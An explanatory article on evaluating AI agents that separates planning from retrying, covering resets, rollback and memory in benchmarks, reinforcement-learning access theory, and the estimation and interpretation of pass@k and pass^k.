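# Separating planning ability from retry ability in the evaluation of AI agents

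## What planning and retrying are, and where tests allow retries

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment through tools, over many steps. The environment can be a computer terminal, a web browser or a robot arm above a table. At each step, the agent takes one action, such as running a command or clicking a button, and gets an observation of the result. Software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, keeps the history and controls the loop of actions and observations.

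A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget. A success check then determines the result, usually from the state of the environment, regardless of what the agent wrote. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The usual published score is the share of tasks the agent passes.

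An agent can pass a test by foreseeing what its actions will do and choosing ones that work, or by acting, seeing the failure and trying something else. In a booking test scored on the final database, both approaches leave the same reservation and so get the same score. The difference matters a lot for an agent that wires money, because a failed try does the damage itself. It hardly matters for an agent that fixes code on a developer's laptop, where a failed try loses a few seconds.

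### A trial in a prediction, or a trial in the world

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences before taking them. This is close to the textbook usage in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Course slides from McGill University (2026), which follow Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, define a model as anything that lets an agent predict the environment's response to its actions, and planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Lecture slides by Machado distinguish experience simulated by a model from experience supplied by the environment. A retry gives the agent the second kind, because it acts again in the environment after an earlier action or run has failed. Planning can also involve plenty of trial and error, but the agent tries those actions only in its predictions.

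Web agents show the difference between planning and retrying well, because researchers have built the same kind of search both ways. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, had a language model describe what each candidate click would do to the page, score the descriptions and execute only the best click. They compared this with a tree search that executes the candidate clicks and goes back when a branch looks bad. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, an agent with neither kind of search solved 17.6% of tasks, the simulating agent 23.6% and the tree search 26.2%. On the classified-ads site, the tree search took 9.9 actions per task, against 4.1 for the simulating agent. The tree search goes back by resetting the sandbox and replaying its earlier actions, so it wouldn't work on a live shop, which can't be reset.

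Current models write long chains of reasoning before they act, and in them they often propose a move, find a flaw and start over. Under this distinction, that is planning, even though it resembles retrying, because the environment has not changed and has returned no information. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a function from its interaction history (its calls to the environment and the observations it received) to its next call, so a model's internal steps do not extend that history. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions, follows a similar rule. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, only interactions that change the game state count as actions, so reasoning is not counted.

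Tools make the distinction between planning and retrying slightly less clear. An agent that writes its own scratch simulation is still planning, even if the simulation goes wrong, because the task's environment is unaffected. If the agent runs the task's test suite on its patch, sees a failure and edits the patch, it has retried within the run (a within-run correction).

Reading a file or looking at a page before acting extends the history, but it is not a retry either, since nothing has failed yet. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues separate actions that inspect the state from actions that change it. In their environment, a state-changing action ends the run if its preconditions do not hold, while a query never does. Their agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and actions with unmet preconditions ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. The models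 were of the GPT-4o generation and had no training for long reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment still shows why the two kinds of action need separate counts, since an evaluator who counts queries as extra attempts will penalize agents for checking before they act.

One-shot competence is the ability to succeed without first failing in the environment. The agent may think for as long as it likes, look around, and adjust to what it sees. One-shot competence is broader than planning, because an agent can also succeed the first time by luck, or from habit if it met nearly the same task in training. It is stricter than pass@1, the standard single-run score, which measures the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Anthropic describes pass@1 as success on the "first try", which is right if a try means a whole run, but the agent may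 fail many times within that run.

A robotics benchmark shows how much first-attempt success can differ from error-free success. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens only counterclockwise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in 50.0% of 120 task instances, but it succeeded without any error in only 6.7%. In the other 87% of its first-attempt successes, the agent made a mistake and repaired it. Xie and colleagues designed the traps to defeat the obvious approach, which partly explains the low error-free rate. Ordinary tasks would probably show a smaller gap.

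### Where a test lets retries in

Tests most visibly allow retries by running a task more than once. The original protocol for the hacking benchmark described in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* runs each challenge ten times and counts it as solved if at least one run finds the answer. A challenge can also have several alternative prompts, and success under any of them is enough. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, has a cleaner version, with three attempts per task, a fresh environment and history for each, and no feedback between attempts. It also allows reruns after infrastructure failures and records them separately from the agent's own failures. This seems right, since a rerun after a server crash doesn't give the agent a second chance at a task it failed.

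When the environment returns to its starting state but the agent keeps its memory, the agent can learn from a failed run. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows up to six complete runs per task, stops at the first success, and compares agents that carry notes forward with agents that start again. Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison on the LEAF tasks whose scene resets. GPT-6 Astra solved 45% of these on the first attempt. With two more attempts, the figure rose to 62% when fresh agents made them and to 86% when the history was kept. The three-attempt score of 86% therefore includes 17 points from having more chances and 24 that depended on remembering the failures.

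An agent may also be allowed to use rollback, which returns the environment to an intermediate state the agent has already visited, so the agent can redo one bad move instead of the whole run. Some ARC-AGI-3 games have rollback built in. The documentation from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, lists an undo action next to the reset command. On the web, the scaffold has to implement rollback. *WebOperator* (2025) first tests the path back in a parallel browser tab, comparing each page with a stored snapshot before replaying the next action.

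Error messages let an agent retry without the retry being counted as an attempt. When a compiler reports an error, for example, the agent can fix the line and continue the run. Sometimes the message comes from the grader. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, the standard agent gets one submission by default, but UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation describes a setting that lets it continue in the same run after the scorer has marked an answer wrong. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, another set of hacking challenges, allows three wrong submissions by default, and the evaluation in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* put no limit on them. This setting is easy to get wrong. Until a fix in May 2026, the Inspect version of 3CB passed each challenge's turn limit to the parameter for submission attempts, so the number meant to limit the agent's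 turns instead set how many answers it could submit.

Finally, a checker can choose among candidates before anything reaches the grader. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) generated many patches for each software issue in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues, and at least one patch was correct for 69.8% of the issues. It then used model-written tests and a model's judgement to pick the patch to submit. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) used a checker to trigger a second attempt when the first looked bad, and to keep whichever scored better. Success on telecom customer-service tasks rose from 70.2% to 76.3%, and a perfect chooser would have added another 4.6 points. Candidates generated in parallel are not strictly retries, because none of them follows a failure, but they have the same effect on the score, and a reader who sees only the submitted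 answer can't tell that there were other attempts.

### Six doors

A small example lets us calculate how much these rules matter. An agent has to get through six locked doors in a row. Each door has four keys, and only one fits. Suppose first that the agent is blind, meaning that it picks keys at random.

With one chance and no second tries, it needs six lucky picks in a row, and the probability is (1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096.

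If the agent can now try keys on the spot without penalty, it always succeeds. The right key is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth it tries, so it needs an average of 2.5 tries per door and 15 for the corridor.

Suppose instead that each wrong key sends it back to the start, but it remembers which keys failed and which worked. It makes an average of 1.5 errors per door, or nine in all, and each error ends a run, so on average it succeeds on the tenth run. In the worst case, it makes three errors at every door and succeeds on the 19th.

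Without memory, every run is a fresh gamble at 1 in 4,096, and the agent needs 4,096 runs on average.

Compare an agent with foresight, which picks the right key 95% of the time before touching the lock. It gets through at the first attempt in 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of runs. If it chooses at random among the remaining keys after a miss, the two agents look like this:

| Rule of the test | Blind agent | Agent with 95% foresight |
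|---|---|---|
| One chance, no retries | succeeds in 0.024% of runs | succeeds in 73.5% of runs |
| Free tries at each door | always succeeds, 15 tries on average | always succeeds, 6.6 tries on average |
| Back to the start after an error, memory kept, no limit on runs | always succeeds, 10 runs on average | always succeeds, 1.6 runs on average |

Under the two lenient rules both agents score 100%, so an agent with no foresight can get a perfect score. Their results differ only in the number of tries, which most evaluations do not report. Success rates also depend on how many runs the evaluator allows. With a limit of ten, the blind agent with memory succeeds about 57% of the time and the one without memory about 0.24% of the time, although neither can predict anything.

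*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a similar example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Finding the combination by blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average, but only five hundred if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting. Simon concluded that selectivity in problem solving always comes from environmental feedback, gained either by trying paths in the current problem or through earlier experience with similar ones. A test that allows retries without penalty provides the first kind of feedback, while an agent using foresight has to rely on the second.

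*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program very like the blind agent. It has no language model and no training. It records every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there, then goes to the nearest untried action. With 4,000 interactions per game, it solved 19 of the 52 levels in the preview version of the benchmark. In full eight-hour runs, which differed only in the number of tries, it solved a median of 30. The program plans routes through screens it already knows, but it predicts almost nothing about untried actions, though it gives priority to parts of the screen that look like buttons. The preview used the number of actions only to break ties. The later scoring rule that The Decoder describes squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so an agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets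 1%. Under the same rule, a blind agent that turned 15 keys in the corridor against a baseline of six would get 16%.

The corridor is simpler than real work in two ways. First, a wrong key rules out exactly one option, so memory can only help, whereas a failed purchase on a website leaves open what went wrong. Bai and colleagues found that, compared with starting afresh each time, written reflections on past failures raised one model's six-run success on a simulated shop from 39% to 55% but lowered another's from 50% to 46%. Second, the corridor may give the agent no basis for foresight. If the four keys look identical and there is no other clue, no agent can have a better than 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding on a single attempt, so failure is not evidence of poor planning. A test of planning needs tasks where the agent could have worked out the consequences of its actions from what it knew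 or could inspect.

An evaluator who wants to separate planning ability from retry ability therefore starts by giving the agent the resets, undo actions and memory it will have in actual use. The evaluator then counts the runs and looks within each one for corrections that the count misses. Existing tests are enough for these steps. Measuring foresight directly requires new tests, first ones in which the agent commits to a plan or a prediction before any feedback, and then ones in which it acts and can't undo its mistakes. It makes sense to turn to published trends in task horizon only after those results are in. Task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve puts an agent's success at a stated rate. The evaluator can then decide what such scores can support in settings where the agent has only one chance.

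## Matching resets, undo and memory to the setting of use

An evaluator first has to decide what happens after the agent makes a mistake. A coding agent that breaks a program can restore the old files, but an agent that emails the wrong customer can't take the message back. If a test allows more second chances than the job does, its score includes successes that the agent couldn't repeat at work. A test can also be too strict. A coding agent can normally run its program and read the errors, so a test that forbids this measures the agent under conditions it wouldn't normally face.

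Four facts about the real setting matter most: whether anyone can restore the starting state, whether anyone can restore an intermediate state, whether the agent remembers its failures, and who bears their cost. For four common settings, the answers are roughly these:

| Setting | Restoring the start | Restoring an intermediate state | Memory of failures | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
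| Code in a sandbox | Yes, with a fresh container | Yes, with snapshots or version control | Within a run, and across runs if the scaffold saves notes | The developer, in time and computing |
| Live website | Only for what the agent hasn't yet submitted | Sometimes: the back button restores a page but doesn't cancel an order | As in the sandbox, but the site may keep a record too | The user, the site's owner, sometimes other customers |
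| Production database | From a backup, which also erases everyone else's later changes | Until the agent commits the change | As in the sandbox, plus the database's own logs | The company and the people in the records |
| Laboratory protocol | With fresh samples, if the laboratory has any | Rarely, unless someone set part of the sample aside | Through the laboratory notebook | The laboratory, in materials and days of work |

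Whether an agent can reset or undo its actions can depend on the details of the setting. A shop with a staging copy of its site can offer an agent nearly everything a sandbox does, but a database without recent backups is closer to a laboratory, where some actions can't be undone.

The scaffold determines what the agent remembers, but the effects of a failure can also persist in the environment. If an agent locks a user's account by entering three wrong passwords, a second agent with no memory of the first run still finds the account locked. A test that unlocks the account between runs gives the second agent a chance it wouldn't have in real use.

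A failed run in a test harms no one, so it is easy to overlook the harm the same failure could do in real use. An evaluator can account for this harm by ending a run at the first action that would have hurt someone, or by reporting the number of such actions next to the success rate.

### The ladder of access

Theorists of reinforcement learning study a precise version of these questions. They ask how many trials a learner needs to find a good policy, and the answer depends on how the learner can access the environment. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished between a simulator that the learner can query at any state, an environment that it can only restart, and one unbroken chain of experience. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) describes another kind of access, in which the learner can return to any state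 it has already observed. Put in order, they form a ladder:

- With a full simulator, the learner can ask what any action would do in any state, including states it has never reached.
- With rollback, it can return to any state it has visited and act again from there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, compare this to save files in a video game.
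- With start-only resets, it has to play from the beginning each time.
- With a single life, it never goes back.

(Theorists often write "reset" for a return to any visited state, which is rollback.)

An agent can need many trials even with a full simulator. Kakade proved that about N·A·T³/ε² queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose average reward per step is within ε of the best. N is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps in a run. This is practical for a puzzle with a few thousand positions but not for the web, where the number of possible pages has no practical limit. Kakade also describes a method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng whose query count doesn't depend on the number of states. It simulates a tree of possible futures from the current state and picks the action that looks best, but the number of queries grows exponentially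 with how far ahead it looks. Without randomness, four actions and ten steps give 4¹⁰ futures, about a million. Kearns and colleagues proved that in some environments any method of this kind has this exponential growth.

The clearest proven difference between neighbouring levels is between rollback and start-only resets. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) studied problems in which the long-run value of every action is a weighted sum of d known features and the best action always beats the next best by a fixed margin. With a full simulator, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d and the number of steps. They proved that with start-only resets it can grow exponentially with the smaller of the two. Li and colleagues then showed that rollback is enough to keep the growth polynomial.

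The environment in the proof by Wang and colleagues shows why. At every step, each action has at least a 50% chance of leading to a dead end. The learner gets no useful information until the last step, unless by chance it picks the best of an enormous number of actions. If it can reset only to the start, it needs at least 2²⁰ runs on average, about a million, to get through twenty steps. With rollback, it can go back one step after each fall. For nearly all actions, the chance of surviving a step is between one in six and one in two, so each step takes two to six tries on average and twenty steps take 40 to 120. The corridor of six doors is a smaller example of the same difference.

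Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the positive results on rollback to learners that use more flexible models, such as neural networks. Their algorithm returns to a visited state and repeats the same action many times to get a reliable average of the outcomes. A learner that can reset only to the start may never see that state again. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that no such learner can match their result under the same assumptions. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) proves that rollback can reduce computation as well as the number of trials.

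Rollback doesn't help every learner, though. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a list of candidate policies, but no class of functions for estimating how good each state is, can need an unmanageable number of runs even with rollback. This is true even when the list contains the best policy. Rollback helps an agent much more if it can tell promising states from bad ones, which depends partly on foresight.

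When there are no resets, a lot depends on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) gave simulated robots one long run each, with something new in the environment, such as a strong wind or a row of hurdles. A standard algorithm that went on learning during the run succeeded in 19 of 40 runs over four environments. It had learned in episodes, where a reset rescues the robot from any unfamiliar situation, and without resets it tended to drift when it got into one. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, which rewards the robot for getting back to the more valuable situations in its earlier experience, succeeded in 35 of 40. But they assumed that the robot could recover from any mistake, and each run lasted up to 200,000 steps, which left room for thousands of retries even without resets.

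Without that assumption, no number of steps is enough. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't tell them apart beforehand can only guess. Some theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by covering only what the agent does from its current state onwards, so an agent that has chosen the low-reward action counts as optimal from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They proved that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero over time, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. An evaluator who plans to deploy an agent with a supervisor on call should probably include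 the supervisor in the test and count the agent's questions.

These theorems concern worst cases and learners that start with little knowledge. A language model starts with a lot, so the theorems don't predict its scores. But they show that a change in access alone can make a hopeless task easy, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reset rules.

When the agent uses rollback also matters. A learner may go back to earlier states only during training, or it may need to go back every time it chooses an action. Mhammedi and colleagues call the second kind of policy non-executable. An agent that earns its score by undoing moves during the test has a non-executable policy in this sense and cannot be used in a setting without undo.

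### Clicking first or predicting first

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) addresses a problem with web agents: their errors compound with each step, because an agent that has reached a bad page can't easily repair the mistake. If an agent picks a wrong action 5% of the time and can't repair any of them, it completes a 20-step task in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). If it could notice each mistake, go back and choose once more with the same odds, it would fail at only 0.25% of steps and complete about 95% of runs. The paper's search gives the agent such a second choice by exploring several paths and backtracking.

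The method assumes that a website is deterministic, meaning that the same action on the same page always has the same result, so replaying earlier clicks leads back to the same page. On a live site, another customer may have bought the last ticket in the meantime, and replaying a click on a payment button could make a second payment. Replaying is also slow, since returning to a page eight clicks deep takes eight more clicks.

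Gu and colleagues proposed simulating actions before taking them, partly because backtracking is often impractical on real websites. Their simulating agent beat agents without any search on three benchmarks, and they reported that it was four to five times as efficient as tree search. These results date from 2024 and depend on GPT-4o-class models, so the difference in success between the two methods may well have changed.

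Part of the agent's foresight came from training on web interactions. Gu and colleagues trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million synthetic examples, after which it performed about as well as GPT-4o as the simulator. With further training on particular environments, it did better than GPT-4o. A high first-try score on a familiar site may therefore be partly due to trials on that site before the test. This is legitimate if the agent will have the same preparation in actual use, but an evaluator can learn little from the score about new sites.

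Rollback also makes budgets difficult to compare. Bai and colleagues examined the settings used for Language Agent Tree Search, a 2024 method, on a simulated shop. The search and a baseline that picks the best of several runs both had a nominal budget of 30. But each of the 30 rounds of search could go 15 steps deep and try five actions at each step, so the search could execute up to 2,250 actions and observe their results. The original paper doesn't report how many it used.

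### What another run is worth without memory

In VRL-Bench, Bai and colleagues removed rollback and kept the reset. An agent gets up to six runs at a task, and each run starts from the task's entry page, which the agent has to read again. All methods share the same first run, so none can look better because of a lucky start. After a failure, each method updates its notes in its own way and continues with the same number of runs left.

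The control is an agent that retries without memory. It sees the task and whatever happens in the current run, but nothing from its earlier failures. Bai and colleagues compared it with four ways of learning from failure:

- Reflexion has the agent write a comment on each failed run and read all its comments before the next one.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single sheet of advice and rewrites it after each failure.
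- ACE adds entries to a growing playbook.
- VEX², their own method, has the model list alternative approaches, divide the remaining runs among them and choose one to try next.

The original versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE learn across tasks, so Bai and colleagues adapted them to learn from failures on a single task.

Three lightweight models attempted 640 small browser tasks from MiniWoB and 100 shopping goals from WebShop, a simulated shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The first row is calculated from the number of first-run failures, and the other rows show success rates within six runs.

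| | MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run only | 75.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 39 | 28 | 33 |
| Retry without memory | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, adapted | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
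| ACE, adapted | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

Retrying without memory added between 6 and 21 points to the first-run score, and without this control a reader could credit those points to Reflexion's memory. With GLM-4.7-FlashX on MiniWoB, Reflexion raised success from 62.3% on the first run to 81.2% within six, a gain of 19 points, while the agent without memory gained 20. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion gained 27 points and the agent without memory gained 11, so at most 16 points came from the reflections.

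None of the three existing methods beat memory-free retry in all six settings. Many of the differences are small, and the 95% interval includes zero in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Of the other six, four favour memory and two favour memory-free retry. VEX² came out ahead in all six settings, clearly so in four. That result is encouraging, but Bai and colleagues designed both the method and the test, and nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison yet.

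One shopping example shows how a reflection can do harm. The agent had to buy a foundation in a particular shade. On its first run, it picked the right shade of the wrong product. With Reflexion, it tried a different product on the second run but no longer got the shade right, then went back to the original product for all four remaining runs. With VEX², it kept the shade, changed the product and succeeded on the second run.

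Bai and colleagues also returned to two of the tests in the original Reflexion paper, using the older GPT-4o mini. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several documents. The agent had up to five runs per question. Without memory, its success rate on 100 questions rose from 36% after the first run to 42%, 44%, 47% and 50%. With reflections, it was slightly ahead in the middle and finished at 49%. The agent without memory thus recovered 14 questions although it had learned nothing from its failures. A paper that reported only the results with reflections could have presented the rise from 36% to 49% as evidence of learning.

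On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the agent's success rate rose from 56.7% to 74.6% without memory and to 76.1% with reflections. Hiding the reflections from the agent a quarter of the time gave the best result, 81.3%. Seeing the reflections made the agent less likely to repeat an earlier failed sequence of actions exactly. It did so in about 11% of later runs with them and about 38% without them, but most of the new sequences also failed.

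Plain retrying works because a language model doesn't do the same thing every time. If an agent has a 10% chance per run of solving each task it failed at first, it will solve about 41% of those tasks (1 − 0.9⁵) in five more independent runs without learning anything. On MiniWoB, retrying can also help because each run uses a new instance from the same family of tasks, which may be easier. To show that an agent learns from failure, an evaluation has to compare it with an agent that gets the same number of runs but forgets each one. Comparing the sixth run with the first, or a six-run agent with a one-run agent, doesn't separate learning from these other effects.

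The control limits runs but not tokens. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per goal and memory-free retry about 21,700. If the evaluator limited tokens instead, the agent without memory could make more attempts, and Reflexion's lead might shrink. The results also come from lightweight models, so they don't show how useful memory is in general. Memory helped more in the robotics tests by Xie and colleagues, probably because a failed attempt there often exposed the hidden trap that caused the failure.

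The relevant row of the table depends on the setting of use. In Bai and colleagues' WebShop examples, the agent buys the wrong product at the end of the failed first run, and the reset cancels the purchase. On a live shop, an agent with six runs could place five wrong orders before the right one, so its user would care mainly about the first row, where success is between 28% and 39%. For code in a sandbox, the six-run figures are closer to what a developer would get, as long as there is a way to recognise a correct result. VRL-Bench reports when a run succeeds and stops there, but a developer without reliable tests would have to check up to six results by hand.

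## Counting attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

In VRL-Bench, the agent without memory had up to six separate runs at each task, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded. Researchers call the share of tasks solved this way pass@6. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. When k is 1, the two are equal.

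Pass@k suits a developer who has a sandbox and a way to recognise a working patch. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day cares more about pass^k, because each failure reaches a customer.

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way of estimating pass@k in 2021, for models that wrote short functions and could easily do so many times. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, quote a well-known τ-bench result: GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% on retail tasks, but only 25% over eight runs. They call the 25% pass@8, but it has to be pass^8, because pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1.

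### Estimating the figures from n runs

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But an evaluator knows only that c of n runs succeeded, not the value of p.

An evaluator can estimate pass@k and pass^k from n recorded runs by checking every possible group of k runs. Suppose an agent makes four runs, of which two succeed, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, one contains both successes, one contains both failures and four contain one of each. Both runs succeed in one of the six pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6. At least one run succeeds in five of them, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6.

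In general, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) groups in total, C(c, k) of which contain only successes and C(n − c, k) only failures. This gives

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The evaluator calculates these for each task and then averages over tasks.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. Any group of k recorded runs consists of k independent runs, so the probability that all of them succeed is p^k. The average over many such groups therefore has an expected value of p^k. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value.

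Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that using (c/n)^k for pass^k, instead of counting, gives estimates that are too high on average whenever k is above 1 and p is strictly between 0 and 1. This formula is equivalent to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times. In the example with four runs, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/6.

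The error can be large. If a task has p = 0.5, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, while the shortcut averages 6.7% with ten runs. The shortcut gives 3.1% when exactly five of the ten runs succeed, but c varies between evaluations, and the overestimates when c is high outweigh the underestimates when it is low. For the same reason, the matching shortcut for pass@5, 1 − (1 − c/n)^5, is too low on average, at 93.3% instead of 96.9%.

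### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% but succeed in different patterns. One, the coin-flipper, has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The other, the specialist, always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin-flipper has a 3.1% chance (0.5⁵) of failing five times in a row and the same chance of succeeding every time. Running the specialist more times doesn't change its results.

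The average doesn't determine pass@k or pass^k because both depend on how success is spread over the tasks. Raising a probability to the fifth power shrinks 0.5 to 0.03 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the average of the fifth powers can differ from the fifth power of the average. With a pass@1 of 50%, pass@5 can be anywhere from 50% to 96.9% and pass^5 anywhere from 3.1% to 50%, and the two agents are at opposite ends of both ranges.

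Real agents fall in between. On the simulated shop in VRL-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 39% of the goals on its first run and 45% within six runs without memory. If it had had a 39% chance of solving each goal on every run, it would have solved about 95% within six runs. Its results here were therefore much closer to the specialist's, and rerunning without memory didn't fix most of its failures.

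A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that retrying can make up for much of what the agent lacks on a single run. But the gap doesn't show why runs differ. The agent may be guessing at something it could have worked out, or the environment may be random.

### How far apart the runs are

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the variation between runs on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. The study combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times on every issue, for a total of 60,000 runs.

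The score of a full pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the batching of requests on the server can still change a token. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case at temperature zero, two runs on an issue in the Django web framework were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file, which led to a patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory, which led to a correct fix.

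The paper is likely to be cited for a gap of 24.9 points, which is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. Devstral-2 made this gain with the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature zero. The introduction describes it as the gap between the best and worst case, but that gap is bigger. DeepSWE-preview, with the same scaffold at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so its best and worst cases were 37.4 points apart. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%.

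These models are much weaker than frontier models, but stronger models show the same pattern. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 284 tasks in answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and restructuring code, with three runs per task. GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 38.0% and 28.9% in a minimal scaffold with only a command line. Codex therefore seems to have raised average success by 5.5 points but barely changed the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs. This is only suggestive with three runs per task, but the pass@1 figures alone would not show it.

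Rankings can change too. In *SWE Atlas*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 6.4 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on pass@1 when each used its maker's scaffold, but only half a point ahead on pass^3. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 199 office-type and consultation tasks, also with three runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly equal on pass@3, at 82.9% and 82.4%, but Opus was ahead on pass^3, with 70.4% to Gemini's 57.8%.

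Ye and colleagues also made the tools unreliable by giving each call to a simulated service a set probability, up to 60%, of failing or stalling with a temporary error. An agent can often get past such an error by calling again. For the three models in the main experiment, pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. An evaluator who reported only pass@3 would conclude that unreliable tools had little effect.

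For three model families, Ye and colleagues then compared a newer release with an older one on the 161 office-type tasks:

| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |

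Every newer model did better on both measures, yet the gap between the measures widened in all three families. Progress measured by pass@3 therefore overstates progress for a user who needs every run to work. The wider gap doesn't mean that the newer models are less dependable. A plausible explanation is that models solve a task sometimes before they solve it every time, and that the newer models now sometimes solve many tasks that the older ones never solved.

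To test whether longer tasks make agents less reliable, Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, in two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The drop varied widely by type of work. On a measure that gives partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing, probably because a document task that takes a person an hour may need only a handful of tool calls.

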